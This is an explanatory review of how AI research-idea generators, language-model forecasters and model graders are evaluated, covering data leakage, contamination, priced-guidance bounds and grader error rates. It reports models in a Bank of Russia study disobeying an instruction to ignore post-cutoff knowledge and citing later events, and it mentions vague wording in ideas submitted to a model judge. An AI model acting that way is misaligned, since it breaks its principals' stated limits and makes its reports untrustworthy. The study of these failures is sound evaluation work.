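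Another program turned each idea, and each paper's title and abstract, into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts about similar research have similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. An idea was a hit if its similarity to at least one paper was 0.96 or higher. Of the ideas based on literature, 81% were hits, compared with 42% of the others.

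These rates depend on the threshold. The program gave texts about AI similarities of roughly 0.91 to 0.98, so even unrelated work scored high. At a threshold of 0.93 or below, nearly every idea matched something. Jiang chose 0.96 after seeing how the results changed, because it separated the two groups well and left enough matches to analyse. Jiang did not base the threshold on human judgments of which pairs contained the same idea. The literature-based ideas did better at every threshold tried, so that finding is fairly safe, but the 81% does not measure how often the model anticipated research.

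The size of the pool also makes matches likely. If an idea had a one in 10,000 chance of resembling any given paper, and the papers were independent, it would match at least one of the 27,589 about 94% of the time. Papers on the same subject resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower. Jiang could have measured it by comparing the same ideas with decoys, such as papers from before June 2023. If the ideas matched those just as often, the similarity would show that they were about popular subjects, not that the model had predicted later research.

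The model's training data also overlaps with the first six months of the 30-month test period. Jiang let the model search only papers from before June 2023, but its training data ran until December 2023. Jiang describes these six months as a safety margin, but a margin protects the test only if training ends before the test period begins. The model may have already seen some of the papers it was supposedly predicting. One of Jiang's examples of success is an idea for controlling image generators that matched IP-Adapter, a heavily cited paper from August 2023.

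Leaving out the papers from those six months would fix this. Both groups of ideas came from the same model, so leakage explains high match rates overall better than it explains the gap between the groups. It could still have contributed to the gap if the starting papers led the model to reproduce work that followed them.

Jiang also had a second language model rate the ideas, and it gave the two groups almost the same overall score, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the literature-based ideas, those the model rated as more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores (a correlation of −0.29), which are based on how influential the matched papers became. Jiang concludes that model judges overvalue ideas that merely sound new. That may be right, but a truly original idea would also resemble fewer later papers, so it would get a lower score on any measure based on resemblance. Jiang acknowledges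 this "conformity bias".

Vagueness helped less here than it helps a psychic. Proposals for "holistic frameworks" often matched nothing because they were too abstract to be close to any particular paper. The program only compared the numbers, so it did not fill in missing details as a person who wants a match can.

### Ten ideas and a list of clues

In *Sci-Reasoning*, Liu, Harmon and Zhang (2026) gave models the narrower task of predicting one particular paper. They used 77 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had selected for talks in 2025. For each one, a model received the main earlier papers behind it and proposed ten ideas. GPT-5.2 then compared these ideas with the paper's title and main contribution. The model that proposed the ideas scored a hit if any of the ten matched.

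| Model | Papers matched | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38 of 77 | 49.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 33 of 77 | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | probably 28 of 72 | 38.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23 of 77 | 29.9% |

Liu and colleagues give only percentages, from which the counts can be calculated. The 38.89% they report for GPT-5.2 doesn't match any whole number out of 77, but it does match 28 out of 72, so that figure may leave out five papers.

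Allowing ten attempts at one target greatly raises the hit rate. If each idea had an independent 6.6% chance of matching, at least one of the ten would match 49% of the time. A model's ideas tend to resemble each other, so Gemini's success rate for a single idea could have been higher than 6.6%. It must have been between 5%, if only one idea matched in each successful set, and 49%, if all ten did. The judge's instructions were also lenient, requiring only that the ideas be "substantially aligned in their core direction".

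The earlier papers helped even more. GPT-5 had picked them after reading the target paper, and had been told to choose works without which the paper's core idea would not exist. Liu and colleagues illustrate their dataset with Andes, a system that schedules a chatbot's output so that text reaches users promptly and at a comfortable pace. The earlier papers listed for Andes include two systems for running language models and two studies of how to keep video streams smooth. Anyone who sees that list can guess that somebody applied ideas from video streaming to chatbots. Much of the original researchers' achievement was thinking to combine those papers.

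The hit rates that Liu and colleagues report are more likely to overstate than understate how well models predict research. They make a fair point about the quality of the ideas when they suggest that the rates probably understate what the models can do, because an idea that matches no paper may still be good.

Outside help can be measured more cleanly in mathematics, because a computer can check whether an answer is right. *OpenFrontiers* tested seven AI agents on 40 problems that people or AI systems had solved in 2026, and counted only formal proofs that passed two independent checkers. No agent solved more than seven problems without access to the literature. The best agent with live web access solved 27, but the agents had nearly always fetched the published solution first.

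### Giving rare matches more weight

An idea can address the same general problem as a later paper and have nothing else in common with it. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave more credit for rarer kinds of match. They had six models write more than 90,000 proposals based on literature published by the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research, then compared the proposals with 11,566 papers from January to August 2026.

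A language model summarised every proposal and paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A model judge then compared each paper with the five most similar proposals and marked whether any of them matched it under each heading. The researchers weighted the headings by making the same comparison among the human papers. If a fraction p of these papers matched another human paper under a heading, that heading's weight was −log₂ p. A heading on which half of the papers matched would have a weight of 1, and one on which one in 64 matched would have a weight of 6.

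Suppose the five weights are 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6. If the proposals match a paper's type, problem and motivation but miss its approach and plan, they get 5 points out of 15, or 33%. With equal weights they would get 60%. The choice of weights matters because the models matched human papers far more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans.

Zhong and colleagues also scored the 2026 papers against each other to get a human baseline, which was between 10.5% and 13.9%, depending on the area. In code generation, for example, the human papers scored 11.25%, and a set of proposals by Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.81%, about a sixth as much. Without the baseline, 1.81% would look like almost complete failure. On average, the models reached 18% of the human level.

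That standard is somewhat harsh, because people writing in 2026 could read each other's new work and the models could not. But the scoring is also generous, because one proposal can match a paper's problem and another can match its approach, so no single proposal has to contain the whole idea. The human papers had the same advantage when the researchers scored them against each other.

Leakage does not seem to explain the models' scores. Two of the six models predate 2026 and could not have seen the target papers, yet they matched more human ideas than the newer models did. The researchers also tested whether proposals without a match were opportunities everyone had overlooked. Experts who reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which gave the lowest ratings to the proposals that shared no idea with a human paper.

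### Paying for every hint

Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, published in October, found a way to charge a model for its help. Their procedure resembles the game of Twenty Questions. The model under test, called the generator, has to arrive at the main idea of a paper it has not seen. It asks a multiple-choice question and states how likely it thinks each answer is. A second model, the guide, has read a summary of the paper and picks an answer. If the generator had given that answer a probability of p, it pays

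−log₂ p bits

If the generator gave an answer a 50% probability, that answer adds one bit to the total, K. An answer at 25% adds two bits, and an answer at one in 1,024 adds ten. The generator can then produce more reasoning and questions until it submits an idea. A judge, also a language model, decides whether the idea matches the paper. Its verdict can vary between tries, so an idea that it accepts with probability q adds another −log₂ q bits to K.

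The guide can communicate only by choosing among the available answers. Even if it used its choices as a secret code, the generator would have to use resources to get the information.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the procedure with ResNet, a well-known neural network design with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, so the layer only has to learn what to change. The generator's first question is which field the idea belongs to, and it assigns probabilities of 45% to language processing, 25% to robotics and 30% to computer vision. The guide picks computer vision, which adds −log₂ 0.30, or 1.74 bits. Two more answers bring the total to 7.38 bits. The judge is certain to accept the final idea, so that step adds no bits.

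Now suppose the generator has no guide and picks its answers at random, using the probabilities it stated. It has a 30% chance of picking computer vision. The other two answers together account for 5.64 bits, so its chance of picking both is 2^−5.64, or about 2%. Its chance of picking all three, and so submitting the same idea, is 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006, or 2^−7.38. It might also reach the idea through other answers, so its chance of producing the idea without any hints is at least 0.6%. If the judge accepted the idea only one time in three, that would add 1.58 bits and lower this minimum to 0.2%.

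The cost varies from run to run, because the models behave partly at random. Wen and colleagues prove that the same reasoning holds on average:

chance of success without hints ≥ E[2^−K] ≥ 2^−E[K]

E stands for the average over many guided runs. The last part of the formula gives a more cautious figure, based on the average number of bits. For example, if two equally likely runs use 5 and 9 bits, the average of 2^−5 and 2^−9 is about 1.7%. The average number of bits is 7, and 2^−7 is about 0.8%.

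The same method penalizes repeated attempts. A generator can submit eight ideas if it divides its probability among them. If it gives each idea one-eighth and only one passes, the penalty is three bits. By the same rule, the penalty for the ten attempts in *Sci-Reasoning* would be about 3.3 bits, and the list of earlier papers would add to it.

### Two judges and 87 papers

The researchers tested five models on 87 papers that had topped a daily list on the AI site Hugging Face between May and early September 2026. They excluded papers that any of the models could recall from the title alone. GPT-5.5 judged the ideas by two rules. As the Directional judge, it required a concrete, plausible idea with the right research direction and type of contribution. As the Essence judge, it also required the idea to include the paper's central object, such as its main method, and the mechanism or principle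 that defines it.

The table gives the median cost under each rule. The best single model was Anthropic's Opus 5 under the Directional judge and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 under the Essence judge. The mixture picks at random among those two models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The last row gives the cost of reproducing a summary of the paper exactly with GLM 5.3, a model with public weights.

| What has to match | Best single model | Mixture of three | GLM 5.3 |
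|---|---|---|---|
| Direction and type of contribution | 47.5 bits | 43.2 bits | 59.9 bits |
| Central object and mechanism as well | 69.9 bits | 55.8 bits | 102.4 bits |
| Every word of the summary | not measured | not measured | 1,147.1 bits |

A requirement of 69.9 bits implies a chance of at least about one in a billion trillion, and 47.5 bits implies at least about one in 200 trillion. The clearest comparison of the two rules comes from the 74 papers on which Opus 5 satisfied both judges, where it needed an average of 56.8 bits for the Directional judge and 72.2 for the Essence judge. The extra 15.4 bits lower the minimum chance by a factor of about 43,000.

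One run shows what those extra bits added. The target was SkillNet, a shared library of skills for AI agents. The generator used 11.9 bits to find the research area, and by 32.8 bits it had the idea of a reusable skill library. At 48.2 bits it had a shared hub in which a language model decides which skills to keep, and the Directional judge accepted this. To satisfy the Essence judge, the generator also had to learn from the guide that SkillNet organises its skills by type and relationship, and its idea passed at 64.1 bits. The idea still left out that SkillNet creates skills automatically from sources such as GitHub repositories, which an even stricter judge might have required.

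### Why the result is only a lower bound

The calculation counts only the route that the guide and generator happened to take, so one in 10²¹ is not an estimate of the model's real chance of having the idea. Better questions or a better guide could find a route that needs less guidance, even if the generator knew no more. The researchers also limited their spending on running the models, which could only increase the measured amount of guidance.

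The mixture of three models scored better even though none of the three had improved. Choosing one of them at random adds 1.58 bits, but for each paper the mixture benefits from whichever model found a route that needs few bits. The median number of bits needed fell by 14.1, which raised the minimum chance by a factor of about 18,000.

Each figure also concerns one particular paper. A language model may have good research ideas while being very unlikely to have the one in a given paper, just as it can write a good sentence that it had almost no chance of writing word for word. The figures are more useful for comparing models. Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were almost level on the median paper, but Opus 5 needed 141.3 bits to satisfy the Essence judge on 80% of the papers, while Fable 5.1 needed 104.3.

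The minimum is for the chance of satisfying the judge. If the judge accepts ideas that do not really match, the chance of producing the paper's idea could be lower than this minimum. Wen and colleagues noticed vague wording in some submitted ideas but no more serious attempts to exploit the judge. Having the judge compare each accepted idea with the summaries of other papers would show how often it accepts a wrong match.

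Priced Guidance also measures only whether a model could produce an idea at least once in a vast number of tries, not whether it would rate that idea as good. Co-Scientist did rank its hypotheses before Penadés's team compared them with the discovery, but nobody measured how many bits of guidance the 2023 paper provided.

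## Language models tested on events that have already happened

In backtesting, researchers ask a model to forecast events that have already happened, limit it to information from before a chosen past date, and compare its forecasts with the outcomes. They get a score at once, but the score means little if the model already has the answer. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model today who will win the 2022 World Cup. The model names Argentina with near certainty because its training data included reports of the final.

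Strict grading can't catch leakage, where a model has already seen the outcome it is asked to predict. Strict criteria work against psychics and pundits because they prevent a grader from stretching a claim to fit the outcome. But a model that has seen reports of a match can satisfy any criteria, even one that requires the exact final score.

*Backtesting with LLMs*, a post by FutureSearch, a company that develops AI forecasters, points out that nobody backtests human traders, because traders can't forget how the 2016 Brexit vote turned out. Language models have a similar problem because they may have learned the outcome in training, whereas a simple statistical model uses only the figures it receives.

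### How the answer reaches the model

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) traces leakage to training data, search results and the choice of questions.

Developers usually publish a cutoff date for a model's training data, and many backtests assume that the model contains no later information. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the model answered that it had no information about anything after that. But when researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it answered that President Biden had met Xi Jinping on 15 November. That date had become public only a week before the meeting, although the answer may have been a good guess, because newspapers had discussed a November visit in October. A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff if the developer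 does not later update the model or its standing instructions. HindSight, which compared AI-generated ideas with later papers, made the plainer mistake of starting its test period before the model's training data ended.

A search engine can also supply the answer. Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group of atomic bomb survivors, won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the group with results limited to January to September of that year, one result was dated January but highlighted the prize. Old pages can leak information too, if the engine picks them because of later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with COVID-19. This example is only suggestive, because nobody can rerun the Google of 2018 to compare.

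The choice of questions can give away answers even when the model has no information about the events. Suppose researchers build a backtest in 2026 from 100 questions written in 2020, each about whether some event will happen by 2040. Ten of the events have happened, so those questions have resolved yes. The other 90 are still open, because nobody can mark them no until the deadline passes. The researchers need known answers, so they keep only the ten resolved questions, and every answer in the test is yes.

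If a backtest run before 2040 asks whether something will happen before 2040, a model that knows the test date can deduce that the answer is yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. It answers 100% each time and gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while a forecaster who sensibly gave each event a 30% chance would score 0.49. For questions about whether something will last, the same logic gives a no. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" could resolve yes only in 2026, so in a backtest run in 2025 the answer had to be no.

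Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early in this way, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another dataset the share was at least 10%. If these questions were otherwise as hard as the rest, answering them perfectly would improve an average Brier score by only 4% in the first dataset and 10% in the second. Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping only questions that could have resolved either way by the time of the test.

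A similar problem arises when researchers use a language model to write backtest questions from later news reports. These reports mostly cover things that happened, often in odd detail. One dataset included a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly by exploiting such patterns.

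Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that published scores would fall without these flaws. Later studies measured how much some of the flaws matter.

### Searching the web as of an earlier date

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (ACL 2026). They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus and had a language model write 10 to 20 searches for each. They set the filters to exclude anything dated after the day the question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question from each engine. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then rated how much each page revealed about the answer.

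About a third of the pages contained information from after the cutoff. The table shows the share of questions for which at least one page leaked something relevant.

| Most revealing page found | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| At least some later information on the topic | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| At least a weak hint about the answer | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| At least a major clue | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

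Some websites had kept updating old pages. For a 2021 question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a database of missile tests first published in 2017 but now listing launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so checking the printed date would not have revealed that the page contained later information.

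Missing information can also reveal an answer. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a timeline of their conflicts that ran to 2025 and included no war. A filter that deletes later facts would miss this clue because there is no fact to delete.

To measure the effect on forecasts, the researchers used 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. Without any pages, gpt-oss-120b had an average Brier score of 0.244, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. Giving it only leak-free pages hardly changed the score (0.242), while giving it only pages that contained a major clue or the answer improved it to 0.108.

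The effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary backtest, because the researchers chose questions with a known leak and removed the harmless pages that a real search would have mixed in. On average, only 2.6 of the roughly 100 pages for each of these questions revealed the answer, so someone who read ten at random would have about a 23% chance of finding the answer. But forecasting systems look for the most relevant page instead of reading at random, and that page is often the one with the answer.

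The grader, gpt-oss-120b, was also given the correct answer along with each page, so it may have found clues where an uninformed reader would not. Two people rated 134 pages by the same rules, and the model's ratings matched their final ratings exactly 76% of the time. Most disagreements were by a single level. Even if the model's ratings were somewhat too high, date filters alone are not enough for a backtest.

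### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Some economists instruct a model not to use anything it learned about the years after a chosen date. *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper by Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), introduces a way to check whether models follow this instruction.

One prompt gives the date as 15 May 2005, the American central bank's interest rate as 3.0%, economic growth as 3.6% and inflation as 3.5%. The model must forecast the interest rate a year ahead using no knowledge from after May 2002 except these figures. A paired prompt changes only the date, to 15 February 2030. If the model follows the instruction, the figures are its only information about either date, and its forecasts for the two prompts should be the same apart from random variation.

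Eliseev and Seleznev did this for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025. They tested three open-weight models (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) on interest rates, inflation and growth, collecting 100 forecasts per prompt. Every model failed on all three variables. Even after correcting for 80 comparisons, the probability of such large differences arising by chance was at most 0.008.

The differences were especially large around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. Given the figures for November 2008, all the models gave lower forecasts when the prompt contained the real date, usually because they read the figures as the start of a recession. Given the figures for May 2021, they predicted more growth with the real date because they recognised a recovery from COVID-19. Some of their explanations mentioned the pandemic, although the instruction ruled out anything after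 May 2018.

A model could fail this test without using future information, for instance if it associates 2030 with different economic conditions. The researchers checked for this by giving the models a cutoff close to their release and varying only the future date. The forecasts usually changed much less, although Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season.

The main test also shows more clearly that the models disobeyed the instruction to ignore later information than that they knew the outcome. Most of the forbidden information they mentioned came from the three years between the cutoff and the forecast date, so a real forecaster would have had it. The researchers found only a few direct references to events after the forecast date. In a second test, with the cutoff moved to the forecast date, Qwen3 explained an inflation forecast dated August 2008 by citing the collapse in oil prices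 in late 2008 and early 2009. A model can also use such knowledge without mentioning it, so an explanation that cites no later events is weak evidence that the forecast didn't rely on them.

### Frozen archives and replayed markets

A safer approach is to store pages before the outcome exists and let the model search only those. FutureSearch collects 10,000 to 20,000 pages for each question while it is still open. But El Lahib and colleagues point out that FutureSearch's published system ranks the stored pages with a live Google search, so the ranking may still reflect later events.

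Hindcast combines an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments with questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Its software checks the exact time of every post, so the model can't read anything written after a chosen moment. The market's price at that moment serves as a human forecast for comparison. On 216 questions, access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. The largest percentage improvement was from 0.234 to 0.179.

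The archive can't remove what a model learned in training, so Hindcast uses models that predate the test period. The way the researchers chose the questions is a bigger weakness. For each market, a language model searched the archive for posts supporting the actual result, and the researchers kept only the markets where it found strong evidence. This probably left out many cases in which Reddit posts confidently supported the wrong result, which would make searching the archive look more useful than it was.

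In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) replay 1,568 Polymarket events, each at several dates, with 18.8 million news articles for models to search. They tested 12 models on 230 of these events from March to May 2026. Research tools improved every model, but none beat the market. The best model scored 0.546 and the market 0.498 on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better.

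An archive of web pages can leak later information to a model if its dates are wrong. Forecast-Dojo dates 58.6% of its articles by the publication time in the page's code rather than the time a crawler saved the text. If a website edited an article between those times, the later text can appear under the earlier date. The researchers used a language model to look for such leaks, but gave it only the 15 top-ranked articles for each event.

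They also had little margin for errors in the training cutoffs. GPT-5.6 Sol's reported cutoff was two weeks before the test period began, while Paleka and colleagues recommend a gap of a few months. The choice of events also favours the market in the comparison. Among events whose prices moved only moderately, the researchers kept those where the price had moved towards the eventual result and dropped the rest.

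In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) searched the live web instead. They filtered the results by date, then used another language model to remove any that seemed to contain later information. That model had no access to the question or the answer, so it could not favour results based on the answer they supported. Four forecasting models answered the same 300 questions under three conditions, and the table gives their scores out of 100.

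| Model | No search | Date filter and content check | Date filter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

Adding the content check removed between two-fifths and three-fifths of the apparent benefit of search. It made more difference than the choice of model, since all 27 model configurations in the main experiment scored within 11 points of each other. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because the check discarded nearly 60% of the search results, including legitimate schedules and speculation about future events.

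An audit found later facts in 137 of 10,000 results (1.37%) that had passed the check. A model reads several results per question, so its chance of seeing at least one leak is higher. If it reads eight and the leaks are independent, that chance is about 10%. Many of these leaks would not reveal the answer, though.

Ma and colleagues also list risks that their filters can't remove. A company may have trained its model on later data than it reports, or updated it without notice. A question's wording may hint at the result. For one question, about a race in Monaco, the dataset gave the answer a later date than it should have, so a report of the race was already available on the last permitted day. The researchers left the question in because removing questions after seeing the models' answers would have changed the test.

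*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) combines a frozen archive with a screened web search. A language model screened about 300,000 web pages and withheld 16% of them. The benchmark posed 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. Every model was also run without search, which helps check for answers remembered from training. Always forecasting 50% scores 50 on the benchmark's scale, and perfect forecasts score 100. The best model without search scored 55, so none seems to have remembered many outcomes. Search raised scores by 3.4 points on average, so models can benefit from clean evidence, although gpt-oss-120b did not in the experiment by El Lahib and colleagues.

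### Leaked answers in ordinary tests

Tests that don't involve forecasting can have the same fault, called contamination. If a model's training data includes the questions and solutions, the model can repeat a solution that it could not have worked out. Automatic marking doesn't catch this, because the remembered solution is correct.

This problem affected SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software on which forecasters had predicted scores of 85% and 88%. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had released the Verified version in 2024, called the test "increasingly contaminated" in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Moen (2026), in *OpenAI Abandons SWE-bench Verified After Finding 59% of Failed Tests Were Flawed*, reports that the company found evidence that all the leading models had been trained on the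 solutions, including its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

The marking was also too strict. After scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI examined the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the test. At least 59.4% of these problems, or about 16% of the whole test, had faulty checks that rejected working solutions. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%.

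Contamination raises scores and faulty checks lower them, but the two errors do not cancel out in a way that makes the scores accurate. A model that has memorized the official solution can pass a check that wrongly rejects other working solutions, while a more capable model that has never seen that solution may fail. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect more memorization rather than more skill. Anyone who forecast scores on this test was also partly predicting how much of it would leak into training data.

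### The case for backtests

Live tests avoid most of these problems because their questions are about events that have not happened yet, so no web page or training set can contain the outcomes. ForecastBench and FutureX are both live tests, and Paleka and colleagues call live testing the gold standard. But a live test may take weeks or months to produce a score, and a model released next year can't take this year's test under the same conditions. Scores from different periods are also hard to compare because the questions differ.

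Backtests are much faster and can be larger, which matters because luck has a large effect on forecasting scores. Suppose the difference between two models' Brier scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2. If one model is better by 0.02 on average, researchers need about 400 independent questions to distinguish that advantage from chance. With a backtest, they can run those questions in a day, change the model and run them again. They can also use the recorded runs to train models. Ye, Wang and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate a larger one's research and forecasts on earlier Forecast-Dojo events, and the smaller model's forecasts of later events improved.

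Having many questions helps less if their outcomes depend on each other. If 100 questions all depend on one evenly matched election, an honest forecaster says 50% and scores 0.25. A reckless one assumes that a particular party will win, and scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong. If many models take the test, a reckless one will probably come first. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing models over several separate periods, so that one lucky bet can't decide the result.

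That is easier with a backtest than with a live test, but training cutoffs limit how far back researchers can go. FutureSearch notes that the models worth using mostly have cutoffs within the past year, which leaves only a few months of events they have not seen. Testing on older events would require older, weaker models.

Live tests can also be misleading, because a model can match the human crowd without any skill by copying the current price from a betting site. Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest giving models the crowd's forecast and measuring how much they improve on it. They recommend live tests for final claims about a system, ideally by having it trade on prediction markets for profit.

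FutureSearch has published a live record alongside its backtests. In August 2025 its system forecast the finances of every company in the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and the firm built an imaginary portfolio from the results. By May 2026 the portfolio had gained 26.6%, compared with 16.9% for the index. Leakage can't explain the difference if the firm fixed the forecasts and the trading rules in August. Luck could still explain it, because the record covers only nine months and many of the shares would have risen and fallen together.

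## Language models as graders

A formula can score a forecast given as a probability, but many tests ask for an answer in words, and someone has to decide whether the words match what happened. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose correct answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". A program that looked for an exact match would mark "the FBI" and "F.B.I." wrong. Researchers therefore often use a language model as the grader. It can recognise different names for the same thing and mark thousands of answers cheaply, but it can also accept wrong answers.

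### Grading with and without a reference answer

A model grader receives a question, someone's answer, a set of instructions and sometimes a reference answer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), a grader without a reference answer rates from one to five how truthful and non-misleading the answer is, while a grader with one rates only how consistent the answer is with the reference. Rating truthfulness requires knowing the subject, while rating consistency mostly requires comparing two texts. According to *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), an ideal grader follows the reference answer it receives. The wording of the instructions also matters, as the two judges in Priced Guidance showed.

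A grader given only the answer cannot detect some errors. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked an AI assistant the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to say, though one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A model grader given only the reply found no error in three attempts, but it found the error when it was also given the passages.

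The same thing happened on a larger collection of claims that people had checked against documents. Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims a grader flags and the share of sound claims it does not flag. Guessing scores 0.5. Three model graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive grader cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for the missing documents.

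### Two ways to be wrong

A grader can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. If it accepts a share s of correct answers and rejects a share r of wrong ones, its two error rates are 1 − s and 1 − r. A grader that accepts everything has s = 1 and r = 0.

Researchers often report a single figure instead, the share of verdicts on which the grader agrees with people. If a share c of the answers is correct, this agreement is

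c × s + (1 − c) × r

When nearly all the answers are correct, 1 − c is small and r hardly affects the total. A grader can then agree with people most of the time while missing most of the errors.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found graders that did this. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had each model check all the feedback. There was no reference answer, because many different comments could help a student. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models and found only about 7.5% of the comments invalid. Most of the graders accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones.

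The table shows how often three graders would agree with people on such comments. The first grader's rates are at the edge of the typical range, and the last grader is hypothetical.

| Grader | Valid comments accepted (s) | Invalid comments rejected (r) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical model | 96% | 25% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 82% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 92.5% |

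If graders are ranked by agreement alone, the one that accepts everything without reading the comments comes first, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught the most errors of the 14, comes last. Some researchers instead use Scott's π, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement and divides the result by the largest possible gain over chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The grader that accepts everything gets about −0.04. But π doesn't show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient, so a reader needs both s and r.

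### Leniency in 2024

Earlier models were lenient even when given a reference answer. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had 13 models grade answers to 400 trivia questions. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the errors when an answer named the wrong person or thing, but 34% when an answer gave only part of what the question required. Llama 3 70B caught 97% and 23%.

The example of an incomplete answer lists the Tudor monarchs as "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", where the reference has Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I. Many teachers would accept that, so the graders may seem lenient partly because the human rule was strict. But a strict rule doesn't explain why some of the weaker graders often accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to a trivia question. Thakur and colleagues suspected that these graders had become confused and graded the reference answer instead of the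 answer being tested.

They also estimated how often the graders accepted answers when in doubt, assuming that a grader gives the right verdict on a certain share of answers and marks a fixed proportion of the rest correct, regardless of content. By this estimate, GPT-4 Turbo gave the right verdict on 87% of answers and accepted 69% of the rest, while Llama 2 70B gave the right verdict on 66% and accepted 99% of the rest. These models are now long out of date, but the models that Jain and colleagues tested a year later also tended to accept doubtful answers.

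### Can more graders fix it?

Jain and colleagues used all 14 graders to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid. The worst single grader was off by 17.6 percentage points for one of the six models that people had checked. A majority vote reduced the largest error only to 14.8 points, mainly because the graders gave no usable verdict on almost a tenth of the comments. Repairing most of those gaps reduced the largest error to 4.8 points.

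A minority veto, which marked a comment invalid if at least four of the 14 graders did, worked better than the majority vote. Its estimates of the share of valid comments were off by at most 2.8 points. But it still caught only 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote. Its estimates were close because the invalid comments it accepted nearly offset the valid ones it rejected. A grader with the same error rates would estimate that 93.5% of comments were valid when the true share was 92.5%, but 82% when the true share was 50%.

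Voting works best when graders make different mistakes, but these graders often made the same ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 graders, so no voting rule could have caught those without rejecting comments that no grader had objected to.

The researchers' other method was a regression that estimated each model's share of valid comments and each grader's s and r together. They fitted it to how often each grader had accepted each model's comments, while keeping the estimates close to the human verdicts where these existed. Without any human verdicts, the largest error was 15.8 points. With verdicts on one model's comments, the regression matched the best vote, and with verdicts on five models' comments, the error fell to 1.2 points. That last figure may not be comparable with the veto's 2.8 points, which is the largest of six errors. Calibrating on five of the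 six models leaves only one to test at a time, so 1.2 is an average of single errors.

### Correcting a score

The same reasoning gives a correction for a single grader. Suppose a model's true accuracy is a. The grader accepts a share s of its correct answers and a share 1 − r of its wrong ones, so the observed score is

observed = a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

Solving this for a gives

true accuracy = (observed + r − 1) / (s + r − 1)

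Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, which make the same two kinds of error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model graders.

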